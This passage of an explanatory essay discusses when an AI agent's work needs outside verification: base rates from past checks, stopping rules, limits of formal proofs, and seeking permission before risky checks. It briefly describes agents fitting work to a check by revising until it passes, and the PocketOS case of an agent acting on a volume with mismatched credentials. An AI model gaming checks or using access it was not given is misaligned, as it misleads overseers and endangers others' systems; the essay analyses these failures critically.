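A record of earlier outside checks is a better guide to whether a task is familiar enough to skip the check than the agent's confidence, which is unreliable. If such checks found no faults in 125 randomly chosen pieces of similar work, the chance of finding one in the next piece is very probably below 2.4% (3 divided by 125). At that rate, the live check in the example is no longer worthwhile. The record becomes less useful when the model, the type of task or the surrounding systems change, so it makes sense to keep checking a small random sample.

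Higher test scores alone don't show that outside checks have become unnecessary. Among the models METR studied, the share of patches passing the tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the share that maintainers would accept. But the evidence for this trend is weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

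Stronger models may also leave faults that are harder to find. Krentsel and colleagues expect agents to learn to handle common problems but still have trouble with rare conditions and facts specific to one organisation. Their example is an agent that knows how to delete files but doesn't consider whether they should stay deleted after somebody restores a backup. People also give stronger models larger tasks, where a fault can do more damage.

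### When to stop

An agent should stop checking when no remaining check is worth its cost and expected harm. It needs to reconsider after each result, because a clean result makes a fault less likely and therefore the next check less valuable.

In the example, 822 pieces remain after a clean live check, and 22 of them (2.7%) are faulty. A second live check would cost about $13 more than it saved on average, even if it found 80% of the faults that the first one missed. If it repeated the first check and could find nothing new, the full $120 would be wasted. The agent should stop using the live check at this point, though a cheap check of a different kind might still be worthwhile.

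The same calculation justifies a second batch of self-written tests. If the agent ran it straight after the first, it would catch nine more slips in 910 pieces, which is worth about $49 per piece before subtracting the cost of the batch. Self-written tests are usually cheap enough to run first, and the agent can then use outside checks to look for slips those tests can't find.

However, two checks can be useful together even if neither is useful alone. An agent might not trust one uncertain confirmation enough to send a valuable parcel, but might trust two. Wang and colleagues' program therefore looks one check further ahead before it gives up on checking.

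An agent should also stop if its work repeatedly fails an outside check. If it keeps revising until the check accepts the work, it may fit the work to that particular check, just as it can with its own tests. Krentsel and colleagues recommend holding back some inputs and evidence for a final evaluation. If the work fails that too, or if two outside checks disagree and the agent can't explain why, the agent should report the problem instead of trying again until something passes.

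### Whether the gaps can be closed

This stopping rule leaves some faults undetected. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally do better, because in an open and changing world no one can certify that the requirements cover everything people want or that the assumed environment includes every condition that matters.

Verifying the requirements would mean showing that they permit exactly the behaviour people would accept. But people often can't state the rules behind their judgments, and they change their minds when they see a system working. There are also too many possible situations to ask about each one. A program trained to predict people's judgments wouldn't solve the problem, because two such programs could match every recorded judgment and still disagree about a new case.

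An agent can't find everything a simulation leaves out by studying the simulation, and a more detailed simulation also leaves things out. A real-world trial doesn't rely on a simulation, but it covers only the conditions that occur during the trial. The world also changes after the trial, sometimes because of the new software.

The argument is convincing, but it concerns certainty, which an agent seldom needs. It doesn't show how large the remaining gaps are, and they may be too small to matter for a simple script that one person will use once. The argument also applies to outside checks. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that a successful release doesn't prove that software is correct. Real use can still reveal failures that earlier checks missed.

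They also accept that some bounded problems are exceptions. Suppose the only thing people want from a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers is that it outputs (*x* + *y*) mod 256 for every pair of inputs. The requirement states this completely, and the assumed environment can include every pair, so both gaps can close. But someone who also cares about the circuit's speed, power use or heat tolerance needs further requirements and measurements.

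Some tasks, such as making a working program faster, fall between the circuit and the open world. An agent can compare the new version with the old one to check many behaviors that nobody wrote down, but the comparison covers only the inputs it tries.

A machine-checked proof goes further, because it covers every case its statement includes. Once a proof checker has accepted a proof of a mathematical theorem, testing more examples adds nothing. But the formal statement may not match what its author intended. An agent that thinks every fourth year is a leap year could write that rule as its formal specification and correctly prove that its program follows it. The program would still treat 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't.

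The outside check for a proof is therefore to have somebody who knows what was intended read the definitions and the statement, which are often much shorter than the proof. Krentsel and colleagues also mention writing several formal versions independently and testing whether they are logically equivalent, though versions that share a misreading will agree. For software, somebody also has to consider whether the proof's assumptions hold in use. A proof that a database survives a crash may assume that the disk has saved the data whenever it reports a save, which may not be true of some disks.

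### When to ask for authority

A favourable calculation doesn't give an agent permission to act. In the example, the live check gains $364 on average, but it puts somebody else's database at risk. The owner may know of a danger that the agent left out of the calculation, or may be unwilling to take the risk.

An agent should ask permission before using access that nobody gave it for the task, even just to read data. It should also ask before running a check that it can't undo or that other people will notice, such as making a real payment or emailing customers. When it asks, it should explain what it could learn from the check, what the check could damage, and whether a safer check is available.

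Questions about what people want also need someone with the authority to answer them. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of asking a question against the burden on the user. They tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without any tuning, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned fixed rules.

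If nobody is available, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the agent to actions it can reverse, such as work in an isolated copy or a database change it can cancel before it takes effect. The PocketOS agent could have left the volume alone, noted that the login details didn't match, and continued with work that didn't depend on them.
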